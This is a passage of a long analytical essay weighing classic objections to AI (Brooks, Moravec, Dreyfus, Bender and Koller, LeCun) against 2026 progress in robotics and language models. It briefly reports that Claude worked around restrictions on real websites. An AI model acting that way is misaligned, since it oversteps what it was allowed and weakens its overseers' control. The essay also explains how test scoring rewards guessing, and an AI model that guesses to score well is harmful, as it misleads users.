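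Rodney and today's agents differ mainly in where their knowledge comes from. Etzioni's group had to describe each command to Rodney in a formal language, and had done so for just over 40 commands. They saw that much of what a softbot needed to know was in manuals written in ordinary English, so it would need to be good at language. Rodney wasn't, but today's agents run on models that learned from such manuals and much other text.

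If a user asked Rodney to find a file called "core-dump", it could satisfy the request by giving that name to another file, perhaps a paper the user was writing. If the user then asked it to delete the core dump, the paper would be lost. Etzioni and colleagues dealt with this by marking some goals as things to find out without changing them. Modern agents can also pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

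Etzioni was right that capable agents didn't have to start as robots, but they didn't develop from softbots either. Developers first trained models to predict text and only later let them run commands, an order that neither Etzioni nor Brooks had proposed.

### Did Brooks see language models coming?

In 1990 Brooks wrote that "typed input and output are no longer of interest", because they are not physically grounded. He added in a footnote that his work had nothing to do with neural networks. Large language models are neural networks with typed input and output. They can reason and use language across a broad range of tasks, and their makers did not develop them from robots, so they are a counterexample to the claim that intelligence must be built from robots upwards.

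The success of text-trained models counts against some of Brooks's claims more than others. In 1991 he wrote that researchers "cannot make assumptions of necessity under either approach" and could only hope to show that one of them was enough. By that standard, he chose a method that others overtook. But in the same paper he called perception and mobility a necessary basis for higher intellect, and in his 1990 paper he made physical grounding a condition of building any intelligent system. These stronger claims are hard to reconcile with what text-trained models can do, at least for intellectual work.

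Brooks answers "No and yes" when asked whether he saw language models coming. On January 1, 2018, he predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. ChatGPT became that big thing in 2023. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper behind its design, had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea the next big thing would be language models. Around the start of 2023, he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic AI.

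Even the "yes" is generous, since language models are deep neural networks, and the same list predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories about the end of the deep learning era. Brooks says he was forecasting how fast ideas would spread, not which ideas would win. He now expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036. The success of language models doesn't refute that prediction, because it is about physical skill.

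## Why have robots lagged behind text-trained models?

Brooks's pessimism about robot hands follows an observation now called Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die young. The parts of the brain that control seeing and moving are therefore large and very good at it, and because they work unconsciously, both feel easy. Abstract reasoning might be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and believed people find it hard because evolution has had so little time to improve it.

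Although videos of robots doing backflips seem to contradict him, many robots still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water, according to speakers at a December 2025 conference (Fortune, 2025). A backflip involves little besides the robot's own weight and a hard floor. Engineers can simulate both accurately, so a program can practise the jump millions of times on a computer. Picking up a glass is harder to simulate because the glass may be full, wet or thinner than it looks, and the robot's hand has to cope with these differences.

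### Lizards, mice and monkeys

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec forecast four generations of general-purpose robots. He gave each a date and a level of computing power matched to an animal's brain.

| Date | Millions of instructions per second | Animal | What the robot would do | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,000 | Lizard | Get around ordinary buildings and handle objects, with a separate program for each chore | Missed |
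| 2020 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learn on the job from signals of success and failure | Missed |
| 2030 | 3 million | Monkey | Rehearse a task in a mental model of the world before trying it | Not yet due |
| 2040 | 100 million | Human | Reason and use language as well | Not yet due, but software without a body already does much of this |

In 2010 people could buy a Roomba, which only cleaned floors. In 2020 laboratories had robots that learned from success and failure, but no shop sold a general household robot that did. Slow computers can't explain this, because a good desktop processor of 2010 could carry out more than 100 billion instructions a second, the power Moravec had predicted for the mouse-level robots of 2020. He had expected suitable software to follow once the hardware was cheap enough, but it didn't.

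Moravec also put reasoning last in his timetable, because he expected it to draw on the robot's model of the physical world. Machines that reason well arrived before robots with a lizard's abilities. This order fits his paradox, that reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement, better than his timetable does.

His evolutionary explanation has problems too. Vision is far older than language, yet computers learned to recognise objects in photographs before they could write a decent paragraph. Skilled tool use is much more recent than vision (the oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old), and it is the hardest skill for robots. The age of an ability is therefore a poor guide to how soon machines acquire it. The amount of recorded data is a better guide, and people have produced enormous quantities of photographs and writing.

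### No library of movements

Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years to read that much. Robot developers have far less data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that learned from over 100,000 hours of recorded movement, which is about 11 years. The startup Generalist reported 270,000 hours in late 2025, or about 31 years. The difference in scale is very large, even though an hour of movement isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, because cameras record much more detail than a page contains.

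Language models train mostly on text that people wrote for their own purposes and then put online. Hardly anyone records the commands that move a robot's joints unless they are trying to train a robot, so developers pay for nearly all of these recordings. Usually a person operates the robot remotely, for instance by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies. The operator may repeat a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. The recordings don't transfer easily to a robot with longer arms or a different grip.

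Many videos show people using their hands, but they record only where the hands went, not what the muscles did or how hard the fingers pressed. Kapor's claim that most human knowledge goes unrecorded was a poor guide to how well machines would converse, but it describes manual skill well.

### What cameras miss

Touch is central to Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the same task takes her four times as long. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles with the one she finally gets hold of.

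A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object beginning to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Ordinary robot hands have nothing comparable, and the people who operate robots to produce training data usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches.

Still, the woman did light the match. She could feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. Surgeons provide another reason for caution about Brooks's argument. For more than two decades they have stitched tissue with da Vinci surgical robots, most of which give no sense of touch, by watching how the tissue and thread move. Vision can evidently replace touch in some delicate work, at least for people who already know how things feel,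 but a robot that learns only from video starts without that knowledge.

### Little time to think

A language model can spend several minutes on a difficult question. Many robot arms need a new command 50 times a second, and a large neural network can't always finish its calculations that quickly. Developers therefore have the network produce a short sequence of commands at once and compute the next sequence while the arm carries out the current one.

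The robot company Physical Intelligence trains its models to tolerate a delay of up to 240 milliseconds between taking a picture and acting on it. A dropped cup falls 28 centimetres in that time. Such a delay is fine for folding a shirt, which stays where it is, but not for catching things.

Small errors also accumulate. If a chore has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it completes all 20 without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. With 99 percent accuracy per step, this rises to 82 percent, and with 99.9 percent, to 98 percent. The calculation underestimates how often a robot succeeds if it can notice that it has dropped a sock and pick it up again, so recovering from mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them.

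Robots that learn by imitation are often bad at recovering. Someone who is good at folding shirts rarely gets one into a hopeless tangle, so the recordings rarely show how to get out of one. After a small mistake, the robot is in a situation it has seldom or never seen, where it is more likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose the robot has a small chance *ε* of going wrong at each of *T* steps and, in the worst case, does everything wrong from then on. The expected number of bad steps is then roughly

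*εT² / 2*

compared with *εT* if every mistake stayed isolated. With 1,000 steps and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each, that makes about 50 bad steps instead of 0.1.

Physical work also demands more reliability than writing. A chatbot's user can ignore a bad paragraph, but a robot that breaks one plate in a hundred would break one every five days in a house that washes 20 plates a day. Engineers can reach high reliability on a narrow task. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics that folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours. The company reported a success rate of 99.5 percent, or one failure in 200 towels, at 68 percent of a human worker's pace. It says the robot's ability to recognise and correct its own mistakes is an important part of the system.

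### Hands and legs

The most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. Falls become more dangerous as legged robots get larger. A robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and has twice as far to fall, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. Brooks predicted in his January 2026 scorecard that walking humanoids would remain too unsafe to be near people until at least 2036, unless engineers find new kinds of mechanical systems.

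Software is also an obstacle. DeGeurin notes that the home robot Neo attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely. When Neo succeeds at a chore this way, its hands must be good enough for the job, but it still lacks software that could do it without the person.

### How a text-trained model comes to move an arm

Much of the recent progress on that software has come from vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most capable, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026.

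The developers started with Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion weights that had already learned from text and pictures. They added a smaller network of 860 million weights to produce movements. Each example for training the combined model contains images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, a written prompt and the movements that came next. Training adjusts the weights so as to increase, approximately, the average of

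*log P(next movements | recent images and joint positions, prompt)*

where *P* is the probability the model gives to the recorded movements. A language model learns in much the same way, with words in place of movements.

Earlier models in the series received only a short description of the task. For each training example, the prompts for π0.7 also give the robot's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. This lets the model learn from clumsy and failed attempts without adopting them as its normal behaviour. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Including poor attempts also partly addresses the problem that Ross and Bagnell analysed, because the training data then covers more of the bad situations a robot can get into.

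If someone asks the finished robot to clean the kitchen, the part that plans in words chooses a small step, such as opening the fridge door. Another model can draw what the cameras should see a few seconds later, which shows details that are hard to put into words, such as how to hold the handle. The movement network refines random numbers into a sequence of 50 commands in five passes. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer sequence.

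### Familiar tasks and new ones

Ai and colleagues report that the model's success rates often exceed 90 percent for tasks in its training data, such as making espresso or folding laundry. The rates fall to between 60 and 80 percent for new tasks, and for familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them.

Their most impressive result came from having the model fold a T-shirt with a pair of large industrial arms that had supplied none of its laundry data. It succeeded 80 percent of the time and changed its grip to suit the new arms. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time by remote control. The comparison favors the model a little, since the operators would surely have improved with practice, but it also suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in the arms.

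Longer tasks were harder. Simply asking the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer didn't work, because this can take five minutes and has several stages. Someone had to coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The developers then trained the planning part of the system on records of this coaching, and the robot then did about as well without a coach. They had not collected any robot data for the task, but they admit that with so much data it is hard to be sure a task is really new. According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that Physical Intelligence has since found a little related material in its training data, which could account for the robot's success.

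Other developers find a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *CogACT2* (2026) compares models on simulated tasks in tidy scenes like the training scenes and in scenes with random changes. *GEM* (2026) reports results for its own model, GEM-VLA, on a standard simulated test and on real robots.

| Model | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar or harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Often above 90% on practised tasks | 60 to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot |
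| π0.5, an earlier model from the same company | 73.1% in tidy simulated scenes | 47.9% in randomised scenes |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 84.7% in tidy simulated scenes | 69.4% in randomised scenes |
| GEM-VLA | 96.1% on the simulated test | 43% in difficult real-world settings |

The tests differ too much to rank the four models. The 43 percent figure was a large improvement on the previous best of 28.7 percent, so a near-perfect score in simulation can hide how much work remains.

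Robots' understanding of space seems to be improving faster than their handling of objects. A model related to GEM-VLA scored 70.6 percent on VSI-Bench, the test about the layout of filmed rooms. People score 79 percent on it, and the best model of late 2024 scored about 45 percent.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced a model with a broader set of abilities, which can control a whole humanoid (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. With a five-fingered hand, it can tie knots and seal a plastic bag. A smaller version of the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Google has since adapted its Gemini 4 models for robots too, according to the references in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

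According to the July announcement, the robots still need to move faster. It gives no success rates. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, explains that films of such feats are weak evidence because viewers may be seeing the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid anything the robot can't handle. The announcement shows that a robot can do these tasks, but not how often it succeeds.

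### Would more data be enough?

The case for more data is that it has worked before. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for recognising speech and objects, and neural networks did better once they had enough examples. Brooks accepts this history but argues that each success depended on people first finding the right form for the data.

Brooks thinks developers who train robots on video are collecting the wrong data, and he names Figure and Tesla as examples. His reason is that touch has no equivalent of the technologies for representing sound, images and language. Speech programs usually divide sound into short frames and frequency bands instead of starting from the raw microphone signal. Engineers developed these methods to make voices understandable over telephone lines. Images reach a network in a grid that preserves which points lie next to each other, and writing is itself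 a technology for conveying language to someone who isn't there. But nobody can record the feel of lighting a match and play it back to another person.

Brooks's history is right, but his conclusion doesn't quite follow. Later networks have needed less of this preparation. Some speech systems learn from the raw sound wave, and many vision networks no longer use the structure he describes, which researchers based on the brains of cats and monkeys. Touch may also be easier to record than his argument suggests. He describes an experiment at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records the readings from its own touch sensors.

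Some measurements support developers who favour more data. Ai and colleagues trained their model on increasingly large sets of laundry-folding examples. When the prompts described the quality of the examples, the model kept improving even though the added examples were worse on average. Without those descriptions, more data could make the model worse. Removing the fifth of the data with the widest range of tasks also harmed performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

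*CogACT2* reports that a model called Fast-WAM, when trained only on tidy scenes, succeeded 77.8 percent of the time in tidy scenes but only 1.9 percent of the time in randomised ones. When its training included both kinds, it succeeded about 92 percent of the time on each. But the developers knew in advance which kinds of change the test would contain, and nobody can list every way a new kitchen might differ from the training scenes.

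The Robot Report, introducing an interview with the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, describes a heated debate between roboticists who want to collect more data and those who favour "good old-fashioned engineering". The two approaches can be combined, since a robot engineered to do one paid job reliably can collect data while it works. According to *Media Monitor*, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whose humanoids move bins in warehouses, called the idea that more data is the answer fundamentally flawed and estimated that robots would need another ten years to do useful work in homes.

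Brooks's forecasts are similar. In the 2025 essay he put the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away. In his January 2026 scorecard he predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He grades his own forecasts, and reports that those he made in 2018 have on the whole been slightly too optimistic. But "pathetic" is hard to measure. Brooks could be right about hands even if, in 2035, a robot folds most of a family's laundry and satisfies many buyers, because it could still be far clumsier than a person.

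### The exception on wheels

Driverless taxis are the main robots that work among the public on a large scale. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, provided more than 14 million rides in 2025. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with the record of human drivers in the same cities and found about 80 percent fewer crashes that injured someone. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the difference is large. The distance was too short to establish whether the taxis prevent deaths, since the United States has about one road death for every 80 million miles driven.

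Self-driving cars avoid most of the difficulties that hold back household robots. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and it should touch nothing but the road. Developers can collect examples by fitting ordinary cars with cameras and other sensors, which can record nearly everything that matters. When the right action is unclear, a car can usually slow down or stop, but a robot holding a tray of glasses has no equally safe option.

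Even so, progress was slow. Google began its self-driving project in 2009 but didn't open rides without a safety driver to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. Rare situations still cause trouble. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 taxis because some had driven past stopped school buses.

The cars also rely on people. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's taxis can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm what to do. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that cars blocked junctions while waiting for answers. Brooks considers the rate of human intervention the most important measure of whether such services can make money. He adds that Waymo pays people about $20 at a time for jobs such as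 closing a door a passenger has left open. This is a good illustration of Moravec's paradox, because the car can drive itself across San Francisco but can't do a physical task as simple as shutting its own door.

### Hard to automate, or necessary for thought?

Moravec's explanation of his paradox makes the same two claims as Brooks's argument from evolution. The first is that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning. The slow progress of robots supports this, although computers now see far better than he might have expected. The second is that reasoning is "effective only because it is supported by" the older knowledge of how to sense and move. The slow progress of robots is not evidence for this second claim, and text-trained models are evidence against it, because they can reason without being able to wash a plate.

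The way engineers now build robots is also hard to reconcile with the idea that thought must grow out of movement. π0.7 began as a model of text and pictures and learned to move afterwards, and people taught it to use an air fryer by talking to it. This shows that language and physical skill can develop in either order. It doesn't prove that physical skill depends on language, since cats move skillfully without it.

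## What can defenders of the objections still say?

Defenders of the objections can accept that text-trained models reason without having learned to move, and still deny that this proves the critics wrong. Some say the models' common sense is merely derived from people with bodies. Others say that nothing matters to a machine, so it can't keep track of what is relevant. The computer scientist Yann LeCun says that text contains too little information about the world. Supporters of all three defences have made predictions about what machines would fail to do, and some now grant that the machines succeed but dispute whether they understand anything.

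### Borrowed experience

A language model predicts that a dropped glass will break because people who have dropped glasses wrote about it. Martin and Williams describe the recorded games in Deep Blue's memory as a sediment of human intelligence, built up over centuries of play. They see ChatGPT the same way, less as an intelligent machine than as the machine part of an "extended-mind cyborg". The other part is the people who write and select the training text and compose the prompts, and neither part could produce the results alone.

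This is a fair account of where the knowledge comes from, but it doesn't follow that the machine can do less with it. A doctor who has never had malaria can treat it using what other doctors and their patients have reported. Relying on borrowed knowledge is a handicap where little has been recorded, as with hand movements or the customs of people who write little. It would also be a handicap if the machine could only repeat what people had already worked out.

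Bender and Koller (2020) made the stronger claim in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and understanding as recovering the intention from the expression. The intention concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Text contains only the expressions, so in their view a system cannot learn how expressions relate to intentions, however much text it is trained on.

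They illustrate this with two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they name.

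Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but the leading chatbots of 2026 give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had overheard only two people, who had no reason to tell each other what a stick is, whereas a language model is trained on text by millions of writers, many of whom explain such things. Bender and Koller had considered and rejected this argument on the grounds that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and responses. But a network doesn't have to memorise them, because its weights store regularities that also apply to sentences nobody has written before. This is how models can answer newly written questions about daily life.

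The claim also has exceptions that make it hard to test. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub and must then say what a program outputs. They call this test ridiculous because the model has never seen a program run. But they concede that the code includes unit tests, which pair an input with the correct output, and that a learner able to interpret these would have "partial grounding". Today's leading models have much more grounding of this kind, from pictures, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. A defender can therefore say, correctly, that these models are not a test of the claim about pure text, but then the claim doesn't limit the machines that engineers actually build.

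In one passage, Bender and Koller's argument changes from a prediction into a definition. They discuss programs that learn to translate without ever seeing a sentence paired with its translation. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that accurate translation may not require understanding. If a defender can say this about every success, no success counts against the claim, and the claim no longer helps forecast what machines will do.

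### Learning what nobody wrote

Developers also train models by trial and error. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that had practised on mathematics problems. It attempted each problem several times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. It had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Its score on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

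There is good evidence that such practice adds less than it seems to. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training. The models with the training did better on a single attempt, but the models without it solved at least as many problems when given hundreds of attempts. Practice had mostly made the models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, an ability they had gained from human writing.

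Open problems are a better test of whether borrowed knowledge can lead to new knowledge, because there is no solution to borrow. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 papers fall into 372 groups, and that the model had received about 4,000 problems. If each group covers one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9 percent of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that average computing use was roughly equal to three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that a computer can check many of the proofs.

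People had still posed the problems, defined the terms and proved the earlier theorems that the model relied on. But doctoral students depend on other people in the same ways, and we still accept that they can make discoveries. Martin and Williams wrote in 2025 that deductive logic did not seem to be ChatGPT's strongest suit, but a year later the human partner often had to add only a prompt.

Mathematics suits this kind of learning unusually well, because a proof can be checked without waiting to see what happens in the world. The results show that a machine can start with knowledge learned from people and go on to surpass them, but not that this is as easy in cookery or diplomacy.

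### Nothing matters to the machine

Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, reviewed attempts to build machines that respond directly to their situation, as Heidegger thought people do. He considered Brooks's robots an advance, but they reacted only to fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do. Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a computer game in which penguins kick blocks of ice, and it followed a rule when a block came close. Programmers had decided in advance what could matter to the robots and to Pengi, so neither system faced the problem of working out what was relevant.

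Dreyfus thought people notice when an unexpected fact, such as a jockey's allergy to goldenrod, is important because they already see the world in terms of their needs and projects. He hoped Walter Freeman's theory of the brain might explain how. But he thought even a working model based on that theory would not be enough, because things would have to matter to it as they matter to us. Programmers would also have to give it "a model of a body very much like ours", with our desires, pains and cultural background, and Dreyfus thought there was no chance of that happening.

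If his account is right, a machine without needs should do well when someone has specified in advance what matters, but go wrong in long, open-ended tasks where the important facts keep changing. It might have the relevant fact and still not act on it at the right moment.

In 2025, for example, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave employees a discount although nearly all its customers were employees. When one pointed this out, Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It also sold metal cubes at a loss. Claude could have explained what a profit is, but the need to make one had little effect on how it ran the shop.

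Better models helped more than they should have if the cause were the lack of a human body. By December 2025, newer versions of Claude, with better tools and procedures, had mostly stopped losing money. They still made odd mistakes. One version was ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until an employee mentioned that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

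OpenAI's figures on its own agents are even harder to reconcile with Dreyfus's prediction. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running finished models. Dreyfus's account suggests that agents should struggle with monitoring, which requires following many measurements and noticing the few that signal trouble, but they did best at it. They did worst at difficult engineering, which is also hard for people who have bodies and care about the outcome.

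Two to four hours is not very long, and the agents failed more than half the time. But the trend is upwards, and other measurements show the same trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update from the evaluation group METR, adds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

A defender can answer that researchers chose the tasks, so people had already decided what mattered before an agent started. This reply has some force, because models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing than at carrying it out. But Dreyfus's problem was how to find the relevant facts once there is a purpose. A researcher who asks an agent to find out why a training run is failing gives it a purpose but doesn't list the measurements that will turn out to matter, and the agent can evidently find them without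 bodily needs or a childhood.

A machine without needs like ours may still need something that plays a similar part. In a note to the 2007 paper, Dreyfus suggested adding reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, to Freeman's theory. A rabbit learns how much reward to expect as it approaches a carrot. If the carrot turns out to be out of reach, the expectation suddenly falls and the rabbit switches to another action, such as dragging the carrot closer. Developers now train software agents with rewards too. As far as anyone knows, a finished agent doesn't enjoy its rewards as a rabbit enjoys a carrot, but the rewards have shaped what it responds to. If that is enough for the agent to pick out what is relevant, needs like ours are only one way to solve the problem.

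Rewards can also teach an agent to pursue the wrong thing. When Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, it may have noticed them but given them too little weight. This is the best current evidence for the view that machines don't share our concerns. It is a different failure from the one Dreyfus predicted, because an agent that finds a way past an obstacle has been very good at seeing what was relevant to its goal.

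### From what machines do to what they lack

Philosophers who follow Heidegger have since restated the defence. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that transformers, the networks behind most language models, appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified. A transformer calculates how much one word should affect another by multiplying matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. The paper objects that the transformer calculates relevance without caring about it. It also distinguishes uncertainty, which a machine can express as a probability, from ambiguity, which calls for judgement by someone with a stake in the answer.

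Dreyfus said that a machine couldn't find what was relevant unless it cared. Defenders of the new version accept that machines can find what is relevant, but say they do so without caring. This may well be true, but it gives no reason to expect the machines to fail.

Other writers have argued similarly. In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid judged that systems combining neural networks with rules were close to showing all the abilities Dreyfus had denied to computers, but in an "almost imposter-type way". *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) describes an argument by the philosopher Pinell, who accepts that language models reliably write fluent text but denies that they have language, on the grounds that having a language means sharing in the world and the tradition it opens up to its speakers. An employer could agree with all of this and still use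 a machine to do a job.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) is more useful to defenders of the objections because its argument still yields a prediction. It attributes models' habit of inventing facts to their structure, arguing that they imitate the connections between things in language without any grounding in existence. If so, the habit should be common to all such models and hard to train away.

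Language models' invented facts don't seem to come from lacking a body or to be built into the models' design. The essay by Components describes asking several models for the tennis player Roger Federer's remark about pen holders, which he never made. Claude always replied that it knew of no such quotation, while GPT-4o usually made one up. Neither model has a body, so lacking one can't explain the difference. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2025. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth zero, so training to do well on such tests encourages guessing. On one set of factual questions, an older OpenAI model declined to answer 1 percent of the time and was wrong 75 percent of the time. A newer one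 declined 52 percent of the time and was wrong 26 percent of the time, with nearly as many right answers. The newer model still made many errors, but such a large drop would be surprising if they were built into the design.

### Text is too thin

LeCun's defence is the most concrete. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and led AI research at Meta for years. His idea of human-level AI includes physical competence. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and that no robot matches a cat's physical abilities. He argues that a machine must learn, mostly from its senses, a model of the world that lets it predict what will happen next and what its own actions will change.

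He supports this with arithmetic. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and LeCun allows each of them about one byte a second. This gives

*16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes*

which is about as much data as there is in all the text that trains the largest language models. A small child has therefore taken in through the eyes alone as much as a model gets from most of the useful writing on the internet.

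But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a second earlier, while writers mostly leave out what hasn't changed. Madeleine, the blind woman Lenat cited against Dreyfus, had plenty of common sense without any visual input. LeCun can reply that repetition helps in learning to predict, and that blind children still learn from touch and movement. The comparison suggests why children need so little language, but it doesn't establish what a machine can learn from a great deal of it.

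In an interview in January 2022, LeCun gave an example that anyone could check: if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, chatbots were getting this example right. Like Kapor, he had wrongly assumed that a fact leaves no trace in writing unless somebody states it.

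Another of his arguments is that small errors accumulate as a language model writes, much as they do in a robot's chores. If each piece of text has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and there is no way back, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is still right is

*(1 − e)ⁿ*

With an error rate of one in 10,000, an answer 100,000 pieces long has about a one in 22,000 chance of containing no errors. A model that works on a proof for hours writes a great deal of text, so by this reasoning the October results should have been practically impossible. The formula is correct, but applying it this way wrongly assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Models trained to reason often notice a mistake and go back, and an agent can do the same when its program fails to run.

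### World models in 2026

LeCun's alternative is a network that predicts what will happen without predicting every detail. Nobody can say how each leaf on a tree will move, and a network that tries to predict every pixel wastes effort on such things. In his design, one network, *E*, turns video into a shorter list of numbers, and a second, *P*, predicts the next list from the current one and the action taken. Training reduces the difference between

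*P(E(now), action)* and *E(next)*

If *E* turned every scene into the same numbers, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so developers have to add something that prevents this.

In June 2025 Meta introduced V-JEPA 2, which learned this way from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, the robot starts with a picture of the desired result. The system predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements, picks the sequence that ends closest to the picture, makes the first movement and then plans again. In laboratories it had never seen, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65 to 80 percent of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, though the tasks were simple and someone had to supply the pictures.

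LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue the idea. The company raised about a billion dollars in March 2026. No publicly known system built mainly this way can yet reason or hold a conversation as well as the leading language models. Meanwhile, developers who started from language have adopted part of the idea. For instance, Physical Intelligence's robot model can use an image of what its cameras should see a few seconds later.

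LeCun's position looks weak for intellectual work. The system that produced the mathematics papers and the agents that monitor training runs had no bodies, and although such models often learn from pictures as well as text, they don't learn by moving around in the world. He could say that mathematics and programming are special because they are about the symbols themselves, much as Dreyfus made an exception for formal domains. That reply works for proofs but less well for research tasks, since a training run can go wrong in ways that no formal system describes. His argument is still credible for physical work, because robots lag so far behind and because, unlike the Heideggerians, he has said what kind of machine would prove him right.

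### Philosophers who still say never

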